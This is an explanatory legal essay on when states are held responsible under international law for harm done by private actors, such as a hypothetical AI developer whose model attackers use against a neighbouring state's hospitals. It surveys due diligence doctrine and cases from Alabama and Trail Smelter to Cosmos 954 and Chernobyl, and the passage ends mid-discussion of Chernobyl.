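# Why states are rarely held responsible for failing to control private actors, and what this means for deterring AI harm

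## How a state can be responsible for harm done by a private company

The international law of state responsibility covers what happens when a state breaks an obligation it owes to other states. It mostly does not apply to private companies. A firm whose product injures people abroad may face lawsuits in national courts, but the injured country cannot ordinarily take the firm to an international court. This limit matters for artificial intelligence because private companies build most of the leading systems and harm done through software crosses borders easily. The country that suffers the damage (the harmed state) has to bring its claim against the country where the company operates (the host state). International law requires a host state to take reasonable care that private actors under its control do not seriously harm other states. A host state that fails to do so may have to make good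 the damage, though tribunals have upheld few claims of this kind.

A hypothetical case shows how the rules work together. A developer in State A releases a powerful AI model despite warnings about it, which State A's government also knows about. Attackers use the model to disable hospitals and the power supply in State B, which loses $50 billion. State B wants State A to pay.

### The company's act and the state's failure

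Courts take the general rules mainly from the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), usually called the ILC Articles. The Commission is a United Nations body of legal experts. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

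Attribution means treating an act as the state's own. As a general rule, the law attributes to a state only the acts of its government organs and of anyone those organs instigate, direct or control. The Commission notes that the law could in theory attribute to a state everything that its nationals, residents and locally incorporated companies do. The rule is narrower partly to confine responsibility to conduct that involves the state as an organisation, and partly to respect the autonomy of people who act on their own account.

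An AI developer's conduct would be attributed to the state if the law had empowered the developer to exercise governmental authority, if officials had instructed it or controlled what it did, or if the government later adopted the conduct as its own. State A's government did none of this. It knew about the warnings and let the release go ahead, but tolerating a company's decision does not count as directing it. The attackers' connection to State A is even weaker. State B would therefore have no case if it could rely only on attribution of private acts.

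The other route holds State A responsible for what its own officials neglected to do, while the harmful act remains the private actor's. In the Commission's example, a state is not responsible, as such, for private individuals who seize a foreign embassy on its soil, but it is responsible if it fails to take the necessary steps to protect the embassy or regain control of it. In 1923, assassins on Greek territory killed the chairman and several members of an international commission that was marking out the Greek–Albanian border. The League of Nations consulted jurists, who answered that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it has neglected to take all reasonable measures to prevent it and to bring the criminals to justice.

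The Commission considers claims based on a state's omissions to be at least as numerous as claims based on its positive acts, and sees no difference in principle between them. So something other than the reliance on omissions must explain why successful claims over private harm are rare.

States have a duty, usually called due diligence, to take the reasonable measures available to them to stop actors under their control from harming other states. This is an obligation of conduct, so a state that made a proper effort has complied even if the harm still occurred. *'Cyber Due Diligence'* (Coco and de Souza Dias, 2021) compares it to the duty of care in many national legal systems, which is also breached through negligence.

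### The steps of a claim

State B must show that State A owed it a duty, knew or should have known of the risk, and failed to take available measures, and that this failure caused damage. State B also needs a forum with the power to hear the case.

The ILC Articles set out the general conditions and consequences of state responsibility, which lawyers call secondary rules. The duty itself must come from a "primary" rule in a treaty or customary law. *'Handle with Care'* (Coco and Dias, 2024) puts forward two customary rules of general application. The first, the Corfu Channel principle, forbids a state to let anyone use its territory in ways that it knows violate other states' rights. It is named after a 1949 judgment of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states. The second, the no-harm principle, requires a state to do what is feasible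 to prevent significant harm from crossing the border out of its territory, even when the activity that causes it is lawful. "Significant" means more than detectable but not necessarily serious, so $50 billion of damage easily qualifies.

Neither rule fits State B's facts neatly, because both concern harm that comes from a state's territory. This isn't a problem if the attackers worked from State A. If they obtained the model and ran it in a third country, State B has to argue that the release was itself the harmful use of State A's territory. The no-harm principle is also difficult to apply because the Commission's separate articles on preventing transboundary harm, also written in 2001, are limited to physical uses of territory with physical effects abroad. A hospital losing power is a physical effect, but it is much less clear that publishing software is a physical use of territory. Coco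 and Dias reply that state practice already extends the principle to some non-physical harm, such as lost revenue and the cost of relocating people. That reply does more to show that the principle covers non-physical damage than that it covers non-physical activities such as publishing software.

If State B overcomes this obstacle, it seems to have a good case that State A knew of the risk, since State A's government had the warnings. State A could not easily argue that only one part of its government had them, because the Commission treats every ministry, agency and provincial authority as part of one state. The content of the warnings matters more. A test report showing that this model can break into hospital networks would be stronger evidence than a memo saying that powerful models can be misused.

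Coco and Dias would accept fairly general knowledge. They argue that AI systems are well documented to fail in situations they weren't trained for, so a state should know that such uses may cause harm. Their example is a state that lets companies on its territory use facial recognition on ethnic groups abroad whom the software was never trained to recognise. This argument concerns malfunctions, but State B's hospitals went down because somebody attacked them. A government can know that models make mistakes without knowing how a particular model could help an attacker. The no-harm principle may require less knowledge. On Coco and Dias's reading, scientific developments that reveal a risk are enough to trigger it, and a state has to keep up with them.

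A state must then take measures that are reasonable given its capacity, and it must acquire the minimum machinery of government it needs to act. Coco and Dias list impact assessments over the whole life of a system, testing, continued oversight, human involvement and regulation as such measures. State A could have required more tests, delayed the release, restricted access or alerted State B. It might answer that its parliament never gave any official the power to delay a release. That is a poor defence under Article 3 of the ILC Articles, because a state cannot use its own law to escape an international obligation.

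Whether State A failed depends on its effort. If its regulator had examined the warnings, demanded changes and reasonably judged them adequate, State A would not be in breach, however large the loss. If officials had filed the warnings without reading them, State B would have a strong case. The Commission also expects more care where the possible harm is greater. In practice, a government will usually have done something, and the dispute will be over whether it did enough.

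The Commission declined to make damage a general condition of responsibility and left the matter to each primary rule. A state breaches a treaty duty to enact a uniform law, for instance, as soon as it fails to enact the law. Coco and Dias hold that a state breaches the Corfu Channel and no-harm principles only once harm has occurred. For the no-harm principle, they add that the state of origin must also have failed to compensate the victim. On that view, State A could still comply with the no-harm principle after the blackout by compensating the victim.

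State B must also show a causal link between State A's inaction and its own loss. The attackers' decision to act also contributed to that loss, and poor security at the hospitals may have too. Proving that a delayed or restricted release would have changed the outcome is among the hardest parts of such a claim.

Finally, an international court can decide State B's claim against State A only if State A has agreed to the court's jurisdiction. State A can be legally responsible even if no court can ever rule on the claim, because responsibility arises between the two states at the moment of the wrongful act, as the ICJ's predecessor held in 1938. Without a court, State B would be left with diplomacy or countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be unlawful but that a harmed state may take to make a wrongdoing state comply.

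### What State A would owe

Part Two of the ILC Articles, reprinted in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), sets out the consequences of a breach. State A would have to end any continuing breach and, if circumstances required, give assurances that it would not happen again. It would also owe full reparation for any material or moral injury the breach caused.

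Reparation takes three forms, which a tribunal can combine:

- Restitution re-establishes the situation that existed before the wrongful act. It has priority, unless it is materially impossible or would impose a burden out of all proportion to its benefit over compensation.
- Compensation covers whatever financially assessable damage restitution leaves, including lost profits so far as the claimant establishes them.
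- Satisfaction is for injury that the other two cannot make good. It may be an acknowledgement of the breach, an expression of regret or a formal apology, and it must not humiliate the responsible state.

State A might help to rebuild the hospitals' systems, but restitution cannot undo the deaths of patients when the power failed, so most of State B's claim would be for money, with interest where full reparation requires it. Compensation would be reduced if State B's own negligence contributed to the damage, for example if its hospitals had ignored known security flaws. The articles do not cap compensation, but they also do not provide for punitive damages, so on paper State A would owe only for the loss it caused, however reckless its officials were.

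### Whether the duty already covers AI

All of this assumed that some duty of care applies to AI. Coco and Dias argue that it does by default, because international obligations are technology-neutral and cover new tools without states having to say so each time. Their earlier article on cyber operations describes a "patchwork" of protective duties, consisting of the Corfu Channel and no-harm principles and duties under human rights law and the law of armed conflict. In their view, due diligence is the standard of behaviour these duties share, not a separate rule.

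In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue on different grounds that states have a duty to regulate AI. Their concern is human extinction, and they start from the precautionary principle, which holds that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Experts disagree about whether AI poses such a threat, and the paper treats this as the kind of uncertainty the principle addresses. To show that the principle can oblige states to act, and not only justify their choice to do so, the paper relies on a 2011 opinion in which a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea treated precaution as part of due diligence wherever there are plausible indications of potential risks.

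The right to life then defines what the duty requires. Human rights law does not bind companies directly, but it requires states to protect people from them. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, expects states to act diligently against reasonably foreseeable threats to life. In a case against Australia, it considered sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has accepted that states can be responsible when activities on their territory cause significant damage to people abroad. Druzin and his co-authors conclude that states must set up a legal framework for AI, with licensing and supervision, regardless of who owns the systems.

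They acknowledge weaknesses in their argument. The status of precaution outside environmental law is in dispute, and a World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a general or customary principle. On a weaker reading, precaution permits a state to regulate but does not require it to. The authorities they cite concern pollution, public health, natural hazards and similar risks. Extending these to AI is a reasonable analogy, but so far it is their own. The right-to-life half of the argument is more useful in State B's case, because people died in its hospitals and the government had been warned, so it hardly needed a principle about scientific uncertainty to recognise the risk.

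The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works on AI policy, is more cautious. In *Governing AI Agents Globally*, a Just Security article summarising its policy brief, its staff write that international law "arguably" imposes a duty of care on states that allow AI agents (systems that act without continuous human oversight) to be developed and deployed on their territory. They add that responsibility usually depends on the harm being foreseeable, and an agent's actions may be unpredictable.

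Several states deny that any such binding duty exists in the neighbouring field of cyber operations. The UK government's *Application of international law to states' conduct in cyberspace* (2021), in a passage the Cyber Policy Portal reproduces, argues that because states have called this a non-binding norm, there is not yet enough state practice to establish a specific customary rule of due diligence in cyberspace. *Due diligence*, a reference page from CCDCOE, NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, lists Israel, New Zealand and Canada alongside Britain as states that treat the norm as voluntary. Coco and de Souza Dias also count Argentina among the sceptics.

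Kenny (2023) makes the fullest scholarly case for the sceptics. A rule of customary law exists only if states follow a practice and believe the law requires it, and Kenny finds too little evidence of either. In 2021 a UN group of governmental experts, which included all five permanent members of the Security Council, agreed by consensus on a text that lists the cyber norm among "voluntary, non-binding" ones. In a parallel UN process open to every state, states could not agree even on that. States do fight malicious cyber operations on their territory, but Kenny knows of no case in which a state did so because it thought due diligence required it. He ties the *Corfu Channel* judgment to its facts, which were that Albania knew of mines in its waters and that British warships had a right of innocent passage through those waters. He objects in particular that Coco and de Souza Dias treat the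 UN reports as comparable in authority to the *Tallinn Manual*, an academic restatement by a NATO-sponsored group of experts.

Both camps hold that due diligence attaches to primary rules and cannot stand alone. They disagree about whether the famous sentence in *Corfu Channel* states a general primary rule that covers new technology unless states exempt it, or whether states must extend the duty to each new field themselves. Kenny's evidence is strong for cyber operations, because governments that believed themselves bound would have had little reason to agree on the word "voluntary". It applies less well to AI, because the UN text is about states knowingly letting their territory be used for internationally wrongful acts by digital means, which is quite different from a government supervising a company that is about to release a model. Going by the wording of its statement, Britain denies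 a *specific* rule for cyberspace but leaves open what the general rules require.

Other governments have accepted the duty outright. France and Estonia have done so for cyber operations, as Coco and de Souza Dias record, and Australia has used similar language. In a statement that CCDCOE quotes, the Czech Republic describes a legal obligation to act against harmful cyber activities that a state knows or should know about, and calls it an obligation of conduct. The strength of State B's claim may therefore depend heavily on which country State A is. France would have trouble denying a duty it has publicly affirmed. Britain or Israel could cite its own earlier statements to contest the claim at the first step. The United States and China, where the leading AI developers are, both joined the 2021 consensus that called the cyber norm voluntary.

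## The cases in which a state was held responsible

If a tribunal upheld State B's claim, the ruling would join a short list of similar decisions. In each, one state brought a claim against another, and a court or arbitral tribunal found that the second state had failed to control people or companies that were not its own organs.

This rule leaves out the claims commissions of the early twentieth century, which handled batches of complaints on behalf of individual foreigners. It also leaves out interim orders, such as those the ICJ made against Myanmar at The Gambia's request, and payments states made under political pressure. For example, Greece paid Italy 50 million lire after the border killings of 1923 because a conference of ambassadors told it to while Italian troops occupied Corfu.

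The table records the finding and the money separately because a tribunal can find a breach without ordering compensation, and a state that is ordered to pay may not do so. The last column gives the number of years from the first harm or breach to the last ruling.

| Case | Who did the harm | Forum | Source of consent | Finding | Money | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama (United States v. Britain), 1872 | Shipbuilders supplying Confederate raiders | Arbitration | 1871 treaty for this dispute | Britain failed in due diligence over three ships | $15.5 million ordered; Britain paid in 1873 | 10 |
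| Trail Smelter (United States v. Canada), 1938 and 1941 | Private smelting company | Arbitration | 1935 treaty for this dispute | Canada responsible for the smelter's conduct | $78,000 ordered and paid, besides $350,000 agreed in the treaty | 16 |
| Corfu Channel (Britain v. Albania), 1949 | Unknown minelayers | ICJ | Albania's letter accepting the case, then a joint agreement | Albania knew of the mines and gave no warning | £843,947 ordered; Albania settled for $2 million in 1992 | 3 |
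| Tehran hostages (United States v. Iran), 1980 | Militants | ICJ | Clauses in existing treaties | Iran failed to protect the embassy, then endorsed its seizure | Reparation owed, but no sum ever fixed | Under 1 |
| Congo v. Uganda, 2005 and 2022 | Rebel groups, alongside Uganda's army | ICJ | Both states' standing declarations | Uganda failed to restrain rebels in territory it occupied | $325 million ordered; Uganda began paying in 2022 | 24 |
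| Bridge blockades (Uruguay v. Argentina), 2006 | Protesters | Mercosur tribunal | Trade bloc's disputes protocol | Argentina did too little about the blockades | None | About 1 |
| Bosnia v. Serbia, 2007 | Bosnian Serb forces | ICJ | Clause in the Genocide Convention | Serbia failed to prevent and punish genocide | None | 12 |
| Pulp Mills (Argentina v. Uruguay), 2010 | Private pulp companies | ICJ | Clause in a 1975 river treaty | Uruguay failed to notify and negotiate | None | 7 |
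| South China Sea (Philippines v. China), 2016 | Private fishing boats | Arbitration | UN Convention on the Law of the Sea | China tolerated unlawful and harmful fishing | None sought | 4 |
| Ukraine v. Russia, 2024 | People suspected of funding armed groups | ICJ | Clause in a terrorism-financing treaty | Russia failed to investigate | None | 10 |

Lists of cases in which a state was held responsible rarely include the blockade of bridges between Argentina and Uruguay. Argentine protesters had closed the bridges in a dispute about pulp mills, which the two countries later took to court in The Hague. Maljean-Dubois and Richard record in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* that a tribunal of the Mercosur trade bloc found that Argentina had not shown due diligence, but did not order it to clear the bridges.

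Several of the ten cases fit the rule only loosely. The minelayers in the Corfu Channel may have been another state's navy. Criddle and Fox-Decent (2026) note in *Pollution* that Britain had no direct evidence of who laid the mines, and that the Court inferred that Albania knew about them because it kept constant watch over those waters. In Tehran, Iran's leaders endorsed the seizure of the embassy, which made the militants' later conduct Iran's own, so only the opening phase was a failure of control. Serbia had funded and supplied the army it failed to restrain, and the ICJ awarded Bosnia no compensation because it could not tell whether Serbian efforts would have stopped the massacre at Srebrenica.

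### What a list of ten can support

The claimants won all of these cases at least in part, so we can't use them alone to estimate State B's chances of winning. We would also need to count the claims that failed, the ones governments settled or dropped, and the ones they never brought because no court had jurisdiction. The list doesn't measure deterrence either, because there is no judgment when a government stops a factory from poisoning a neighbouring state, or when it lets the poisoning happen and never faces a claim.

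Two cases, Alabama and Trail Smelter, show that a state can end up paying for what a private company did. Alabama arose from a war, so Trail Smelter is the only case here in which an interstate tribunal awarded money because of a private firm's peacetime business. The conclusion that states can be made to pay is fragile because it depends so heavily on this one dispute from the 1930s.

Six of the ten rulings date from 2005 or later, so findings of this kind have become more frequent. But only Congo v. Uganda led to any compensation, and that sum also covered harm done by Uganda's own soldiers.

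When and how states consented may explain part of this. In all six recent cases, the losing state had accepted the forum in general terms, before anyone knew what the dispute would be. Several of these cases relied on a compromissory clause, a treaty article that sends disputes about the treaty to a named court or tribunal. In Alabama and Trail Smelter, by contrast, the respondent agreed to arbitrate a specific harm after it had happened. Britain even agreed to be judged by due diligence rules that it denied had been law when the ships sailed. A government that accepts such terms has probably already decided that it would rather pay than let the dispute continue. Consent after the harm doesn't guarantee payment, though, since Albania also gave it and then didn't pay for decades.

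### Trail Smelter

The Trail Smelter case is the closest parallel to State B's claim because a private company did the damage in the ordinary course of business. The Consolidated Mining and Smelting Company of Canada smelted lead and zinc at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles north of the border. The smelting gave off sulphur dioxide, which the Columbia River valley funnelled south into the farms and forests of Stevens County, Washington.

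According to the two awards, reprinted in the United Nations' UNRIAA as *Trail smelter case (United States, Canada)* (1952), the company built two 409-foot stacks in 1925 and 1927, and its emissions rose from about 4,700 tons of sulphur a month in 1924 to about 9,000 in 1926 and about 10,000 in 1930.

At first the company dealt with the farmers directly. After a farmer named J. H. Stroh complained in 1926, the company investigated, concluded that its fumes had done damage and paid some of his neighbours. It also offered to buy the affected farms, as Murray (1972) recounts in *The Trail Smelter Case*, but Washington's land laws prevented the sales. In August 1928 the farmers formed an association whose members could not settle without its board's consent, and private settlements stopped.

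#### The joint commission and its $350,000

By then the United States government had taken up the complaint. In the same month the two governments referred it to the International Joint Commission, a standing body created by their 1909 treaty on boundary waters. The commission's reports under this procedure bind neither government.

The International Joint Commission's *Injury to property in the State of Washington* (1931) put all damage up to 1 January 1932 at $350,000. The Commission allowed nothing for trade lost by businesses in Northport or taxes lost by the county, because it considered those losses too remote. It also recommended that the company keep reducing its fumes until they did no damage in the United States. The company reported that it was building three sulphuric acid units which, with a pilot plant, would capture about 35 per cent of the sulphur. The works would cost more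 than $10 million, most of which the company had already spent.

Temby and Munton, in *The International Joint Commission and Air Pollution*, describe the $350,000 as more a political compromise than a scientific finding. The farmers wanted $750,000, the company wanted to pay little or nothing, and the Commission chose a figure near the middle.

The United States rejected it, and little happened for almost two years. When it reopened the matter in February 1933, Canada's prime minister, R. B. Bennett, and the company's president jointly replied that no damage had occurred since January 1932. But recorders had detected destructive fumes crossing the border on at least three occasions in 1932 and 1933.

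According to Murray, Bennett was stalling because the company objected to paying even the $350,000. For a time it refused to send anyone to Ottawa to discuss the matter. It then offered to pay on condition that it would face no further complaints about where its fumes went. President Roosevelt wrote to Bennett in October 1934, and when the company's president declared the case closed, Roosevelt told his legation to threaten proceedings in the World Court. The threat was odd because the United States had declined to take part in that court. By then the company was also starting to make a profit on fertilizer from the captured sulphur, which Murray says softened the company's position.

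#### How much Canada contested

Canada signed an arbitration convention on 15 April 1935. Article I required it to pay the $350,000, which it did on 2 November. Under Article III, a tribunal of three jurists had to answer four questions. The first was whether the smelter had caused damage since the start of 1932 and, if so, what indemnity was due. The second was whether the smelter should refrain from causing damage in future, and the third was what operating rules it should follow. The fourth was what compensation, if any, should follow from the answers to the second and third questions.

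None of the four questions was whether Canada had broken international law. In 1938 the tribunal described Canada as having "assumed by the Convention an international responsibility" for the damage. In 1941 it set out the principle that made the case famous, that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. It limited this principle to cases where the consequences are serious and the injury is proved by clear and convincing evidence. It also noted that Canada had not questioned a state's general duty to protect other states from harmful acts by individuals within its jurisdiction.

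Canada did dispute how much damage there was, how far the fumes had travelled, and whether fire, drought or logging had killed the trees. State B would face similar arguments over causation, but State A would also deny that it owed a duty or had been careless, and would probably refuse to arbitrate.

The tribunal held Canada responsible "for the conduct of the Trail Smelter" and wrote almost nothing about whether Canadian officials had taken reasonable care. This goes beyond the general rule that a private company's acts are not the state's own. The tribunal added that Canada had a duty, apart from the convention, to control the smelter, and later lawyers have built on that sentence. Criddle and Fox-Decent go further and read the dispute as an example of due diligence, arguing that Canada met the standard by cooperating with the United States and accepting arbitration. The tribunal never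 applied such a test, although their reading is a sensible account of what a careful government would do.

#### The sums

For the years from 1932, the United States claimed $2,100,011, including interest, over an area of more than 140,000 acres. The tribunal awarded $78,000, or just under 4 per cent of the claim. Of this, $62,000 was for cleared land and for uncleared land not used for timber, and $16,000 was for timberland.

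The tribunal rejected all the other American claims. The United States had not proved harm to livestock or to property in Northport, and the tribunal thought the losses of local businesses were too indirect. It refused to reimburse the American government for its investigations, which the claim had presented as damages for a violation of sovereignty. It also refused interest on the $350,000. Temby and Munton find the request for interest ironic, since the United States had turned the money down in 1931.

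In its 1941 decision, the tribunal considered a further claim of $34,807 for damage between October 1937 and October 1940. It found that the United States had not proved any damage and awarded nothing.

The $350,000 may not have cost the Canadian treasury much. Temby and Munton write that the government forwarded it on behalf of the smelter's owners. If so, the claim worked much like a lawsuit against the company, except that it went through two governments.

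#### The operating limits and what the smelter changed

The tribunal also regulated the plant, and none of the other nine did that to a private business. Its 1938 decision began a trial period under two technical consultants. For the first summer, it limited emissions to 100 tons of sulphur a day during two short periods when crops and trees were most sensitive. The plant had emitted roughly 155 tons a day in the first half of 1937. If a recorder near the border showed more than one part per million for an hour in daylight and humid air, the smelter had to hold its emissions to five tons an hour until the reading fell by half.

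The text of the 1941 decision in UNRIAA sets out new and more detailed rules, although Temby and Munton write that the decision made the earlier limits permanent. Permitted emissions now depended on season, wind and air turbulence. In the growing season, if two consecutive twenty-minute readings reached 0.3 parts per million and the wind was unfavourable, the smelter had to cut emissions by four tons an hour, or shut down its roasting operations if the turbulence was bad. In rain or snow, it had to cut emissions by two tons an hour. Either government could ask for changes after 1942, and if the other refused, a commission of scientists would decide.

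The tribunal also provided for payment if damage occurred in future, even if the smelter had followed every rule. That is stricter than due diligence, which requires only a proper effort. But payment depended on the two governments first agreeing how to handle such claims. The United States had wanted a fixed sum to be due automatically whenever the recorders showed fumes above a set level. The tribunal refused because it thought this would hamper the smelter unnecessarily.

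Most of the reduction in fumes came before any of these orders. The company opened three acid plants and an ammonia plant in 1931, and its emissions fell from about 10,000 tons of sulphur a month in 1930 to 3,400 in 1932. The award attributes part of that fall to poor business during the Depression. Emissions rose to 6,800 tons a month by 1935, while the governments argued, then fell again as the company added equipment in 1936 and 1937. The timing of this second fall is equally consistent with pressure from the coming arbitration and with the company having learned to sell its waste.

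The small size of the award is a reason to doubt that compensation did much to reduce the company's emissions. The company's vice-president had claimed that treating the fumes could cost up to $4,000 a day. At that rate, the $78,000 award, which covered almost six years of damage, would have paid for less than three weeks of treatment. The company had spent almost $20 million on recovering its pollutants before the end of the Second World War, according to Murray, and in 1955 alone the by-products earned it a net profit of just under $33 million. Temby and Munton conclude that most accounts overstate the tribunal's role and understate the Joint Commission's. The emissions figures support this conclusion, because the company made its largest cuts in 1931 and 1932, the year of the Commission's report and the year after it. When the tribunal first met in 1937, the plant was already much cleaner,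 and the tribunal's main task was to stop the occasional harm it still caused.

For a while, the smelter at Trail earned more from fertilizer than from its original business. An AI developer may have no such by-product to sell. Extra testing or a delayed release can protect a company's reputation, but it's hard to see either earning more than the company's original business.

The United States had also complained in the 1930s that slag from the smelter was fouling the river, but it gave the tribunal no evidence to support a finding. Decades later, the Colville Tribes and Washington State pursued the plant's owner, by then called Teck, over waste in the Columbia. They used American courts and an American clean-up law, as The Narwhal reports in *Teck Resources pegged with 8 million fine for toxic smelter pollution*, and there was no second interstate arbitration.

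### Pulp Mills

The harmed state won much less in the next case about a factory on a border. In the early 2000s Uruguay authorised two pulp mills on its side of the River Uruguay, which it shares with Argentina. The Spanish company ENCE dropped its project in 2006, but the Finnish company Botnia finished its mill. A 1975 treaty required Uruguay to inform a joint river commission before approving such works, and to negotiate with Argentina if it objected. Article 60 of the treaty gave the International Court of Justice (ICJ) jurisdiction, and Argentina filed its case on 4 May 2006, according to the court's *Summary of the Judgment of 20 April 2010* (2010).

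In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the International Court of Justice found, by thirteen votes to one, that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties by issuing initial permits before giving the river commission the information it needed. Uruguay argued that the companies had supplied information themselves, but the Court held that what private operators tell the commission cannot replace the state's own duty to inform it. The Court found, by eleven votes to three, that Uruguay had not breached its duties to protect the river itself, because Argentina had not proved that the mill was polluting the river or that Uruguay had been careless in regulating the mill.

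Argentina had asked for the mill to be dismantled and for compensation. The Court granted neither, declaring that its finding of a procedural breach was sufficient satisfaction. An Argentine campaign group quoted in the Bretton Woods Project's *Court finds fault with IFC-backed paper mill* (2010) complained that the verdict came much too late, as the mill had been running since 2007.

The judgment has had a mixed reception. McIntyre, in *The World Court's Ongoing Contribution to International Water Law*, values the link it made between notifying a neighbour and meeting the customary duty of due diligence. Maljean-Dubois and Richard, in *The International Court of Justice's Judgement of 20 April 2010*, call the division between procedural and substantive duties artificial and object that it ruled out any remedy beyond a declaration.

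Both points are reasonable. If notification is part of due diligence, it seems strange that a state can skip it without owing anything. But compensation is for loss, and Argentina had not shown that the mill harmed the river. Perhaps proper consultation would have moved the mill to another site, but Argentina would have struggled to put a monetary value on that.

Pulp Mills fits the counting rule only if the rule is read generously, because Uruguay's breach was failing to notify its neighbour, not failing to control the company. Uruguay won on control, the part of the case most like State B's claim. A state has a good defence if it has a working regulator and evidence of what that regulator did, and the case suggests that this holds even if the state failed to notify its neighbour.

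### Chinese fishing boats in the South China Sea

The Philippines won its claim that China had failed to control private fishing boats. It began arbitration in January 2013 under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which allows a case to proceed without the respondent, and China took no part. Most of the 2016 award deals with maritime rights and China's own actions, such as building artificial islands, but two findings concern the fishing boats.

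The first case was about fishing in the Philippines' exclusive economic zone, the belt of sea in which a coastal state controls the fisheries. In May 2013, Chinese boats fished at Mischief Reef and Second Thomas Shoal while Chinese government vessels were present. The tribunal found that China had tolerated the fishing and failed to exercise due diligence to prevent it.

The second was about environmental damage. Chinese crews had taken sea turtles, corals and giant clams, and had wrecked the reef around the clams by digging them out. China had laws protecting endangered species, but the tribunal treated passing a law as only the first part of due diligence and saw no evidence that China had enforced its laws against these crews. In one incident in April 2012, armed government ships had protected the boats. The tribunal had little recent evidence for the claim that crews also fished with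 explosives and cyanide, and made no finding of breach on that claim.

The Philippines had asked for declarations rather than money, and China rejected the award as null and void. The award is a useful precedent on supervision for a claimant like State B, because it means that State A could not avoid responsibility by passing an AI safety law that nobody enforced. However, the evidence that China knew about the offenders was unusually good, because government ships were sailing beside them. If a government had only received a developer's test results, State B would find it harder to prove what that government knew, unless it could obtain the file.

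### Ukraine v. Russia

Ukraine created some of the evidence it needed. It sued Russia at the ICJ in 2017 under a 1999 treaty against the financing of terrorism, alleging that Russia had let people raise money for armed groups in eastern Ukraine. Much of the case failed, including the claim about the missile that brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014, because the Court read "funds" in the treaty to mean money and other assets, but not the weapons or training that those groups had received.

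For the remaining claims, the Court considered how much evidence each of the treaty's duties required. A state must freeze funds only when it has reasonable grounds to suspect that they will finance terrorism, and Ukraine's information did not provide such grounds. The duty to investigate requires less evidence and begins when another state passes on credible information about a suspected offence. Ukraine had sent Russia diplomatic notes that named suspects and described accounts and payments, and Russia had not properly investigated. In January 2024, the Court found by thirteen votes to two that Russia had breached this duty.

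The Court rejected the claims that Russia had failed to freeze assets, prosecute or extradite suspects, assist Ukraine's investigations, or cooperate in preventing the offences. Ukraine had also asked for compensation, but the Court only declared the breach and added that Russia still had to investigate sufficiently well-supported allegations.

State B could use the same method. If it learned before the attack that a model released in State A could disable hospital networks, it could send State A the test results and ask it to investigate. That would make it much harder for State A to claim it didn't know. But no general treaty on AI gives State A a duty to investigate like the one Russia broke. Without such a treaty, State B would also need another way to bring State A before a court.

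## Disasters after which no state made a claim

Most harmed states never look for a court to hear a claim. In 1986 a Soviet reactor contaminated farmland across Europe, and a chemical fire in Switzerland poisoned the Rhine in three other countries. Smoke from Indonesian fires has repeatedly closed schools in Malaysia and Singapore, and COVID-19 spread around the world from an outbreak in or near Wuhan. None of these disasters led to an interstate judgment, and no government appears to have filed a formal claim against the state where the disaster began.

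The four cases are not necessarily all failures of the law, because a rule that works well also produces few judgments. Suppose State B has a 90 per cent chance of winning $10 billion from State A, both governments know it, and a trial would cost each of them $100 million. State B should accept anything above $8.9 billion and State A should pay anything up to $9.1 billion, so they settle and no court gives a judgment. If State B's chance is only 2 per cent, they also settle, but for between $100 million and $300 million.

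The disputes that reach a ruling are unrepresentative, because they are the ones in which the two sides disagreed about who was likely to win or wanted something besides money. Because of this selection problem, we can learn little from a short list of judgments until we know what the other harmed states received. And if no court can hear a claim, the state accused has no trial to avoid, so it will pay only if it fears or wants something else.

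### Cosmos 954

One claim from this period was settled. It arose after Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a uranium reactor on board, broke up over northern Canada on 24 January 1978. The Soviet ambassador said that any surviving pieces might fall near the Aleutian Islands and should pose no sizeable hazard. Canadian searchers then found radioactive fragments, some with lethal levels of radiation, across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan.

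Canada relied mainly on the 1972 convention on damage caused by space objects, which makes a launching state "absolutely liable" for damage on the ground, so Canada didn't have to prove that Soviet engineers had been careless. It spent just under C$14 million on the search and clean-up and claimed C$6,041,174.70, according to documents reprinted by Japan's space agency, JAXA, in *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981). Schwartz and Berlin (1982) explain in *After the Fall* that Canada asked only for costs it would not otherwise have had, and left out interest and the help it got from the United States.

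Talks began almost a year after the claim and took three sessions in 1980. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about half of what Canada had claimed and a little over a fifth of what it had spent. The Soviet Union did not admit liability in the agreement, which does not mention the 1972 convention.

Getting half of what it claimed may have been a reasonable result for Canada. The two sides could have argued over whether the cost of searching a wilderness counted as "damage". Canada also argued that the mere arrival of the debris entitled it to compensation, which Schwartz and Berlin considered extremely weak. No court could compel payment. The convention allows either side to call for a claims commission if a year of talks fails, but the commission's award is binding only if both sides have agreed to be bound.

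The United States took a similar view of its obligations in 1979, when its space station Skylab was about to fall. NASA's general counsel said there was "no question" that it would pay for any damage, and that a claimant would only have to show that Skylab had caused it. Skylab came down over the Australian desert, nobody reported harm, and Australia made no claim. The lack of a judgment in these two incidents, at least, is compatible with a rule that governments took seriously.

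### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, five years after the Soviet Union paid Canada, a Soviet reactor at Chernobyl exploded and contaminated most of Europe. The Soviet Union paid other countries nothing. They learned of the explosion two days later, when a worker at a Swedish nuclear plant set off a radiation alarm. Malone's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1987) collects early estimates of the losses abroad. Italian farmers claimed to be losing $3.3 million a day, and the West German government thought its damage might run into billions. The worst exposure was inside the Soviet Union, where nearly 8.4 million people were exposed in what are now Belarus, Ukraine and Russia, according to the United Nations' *The persistent legacy of the Chernobyl disaster*.

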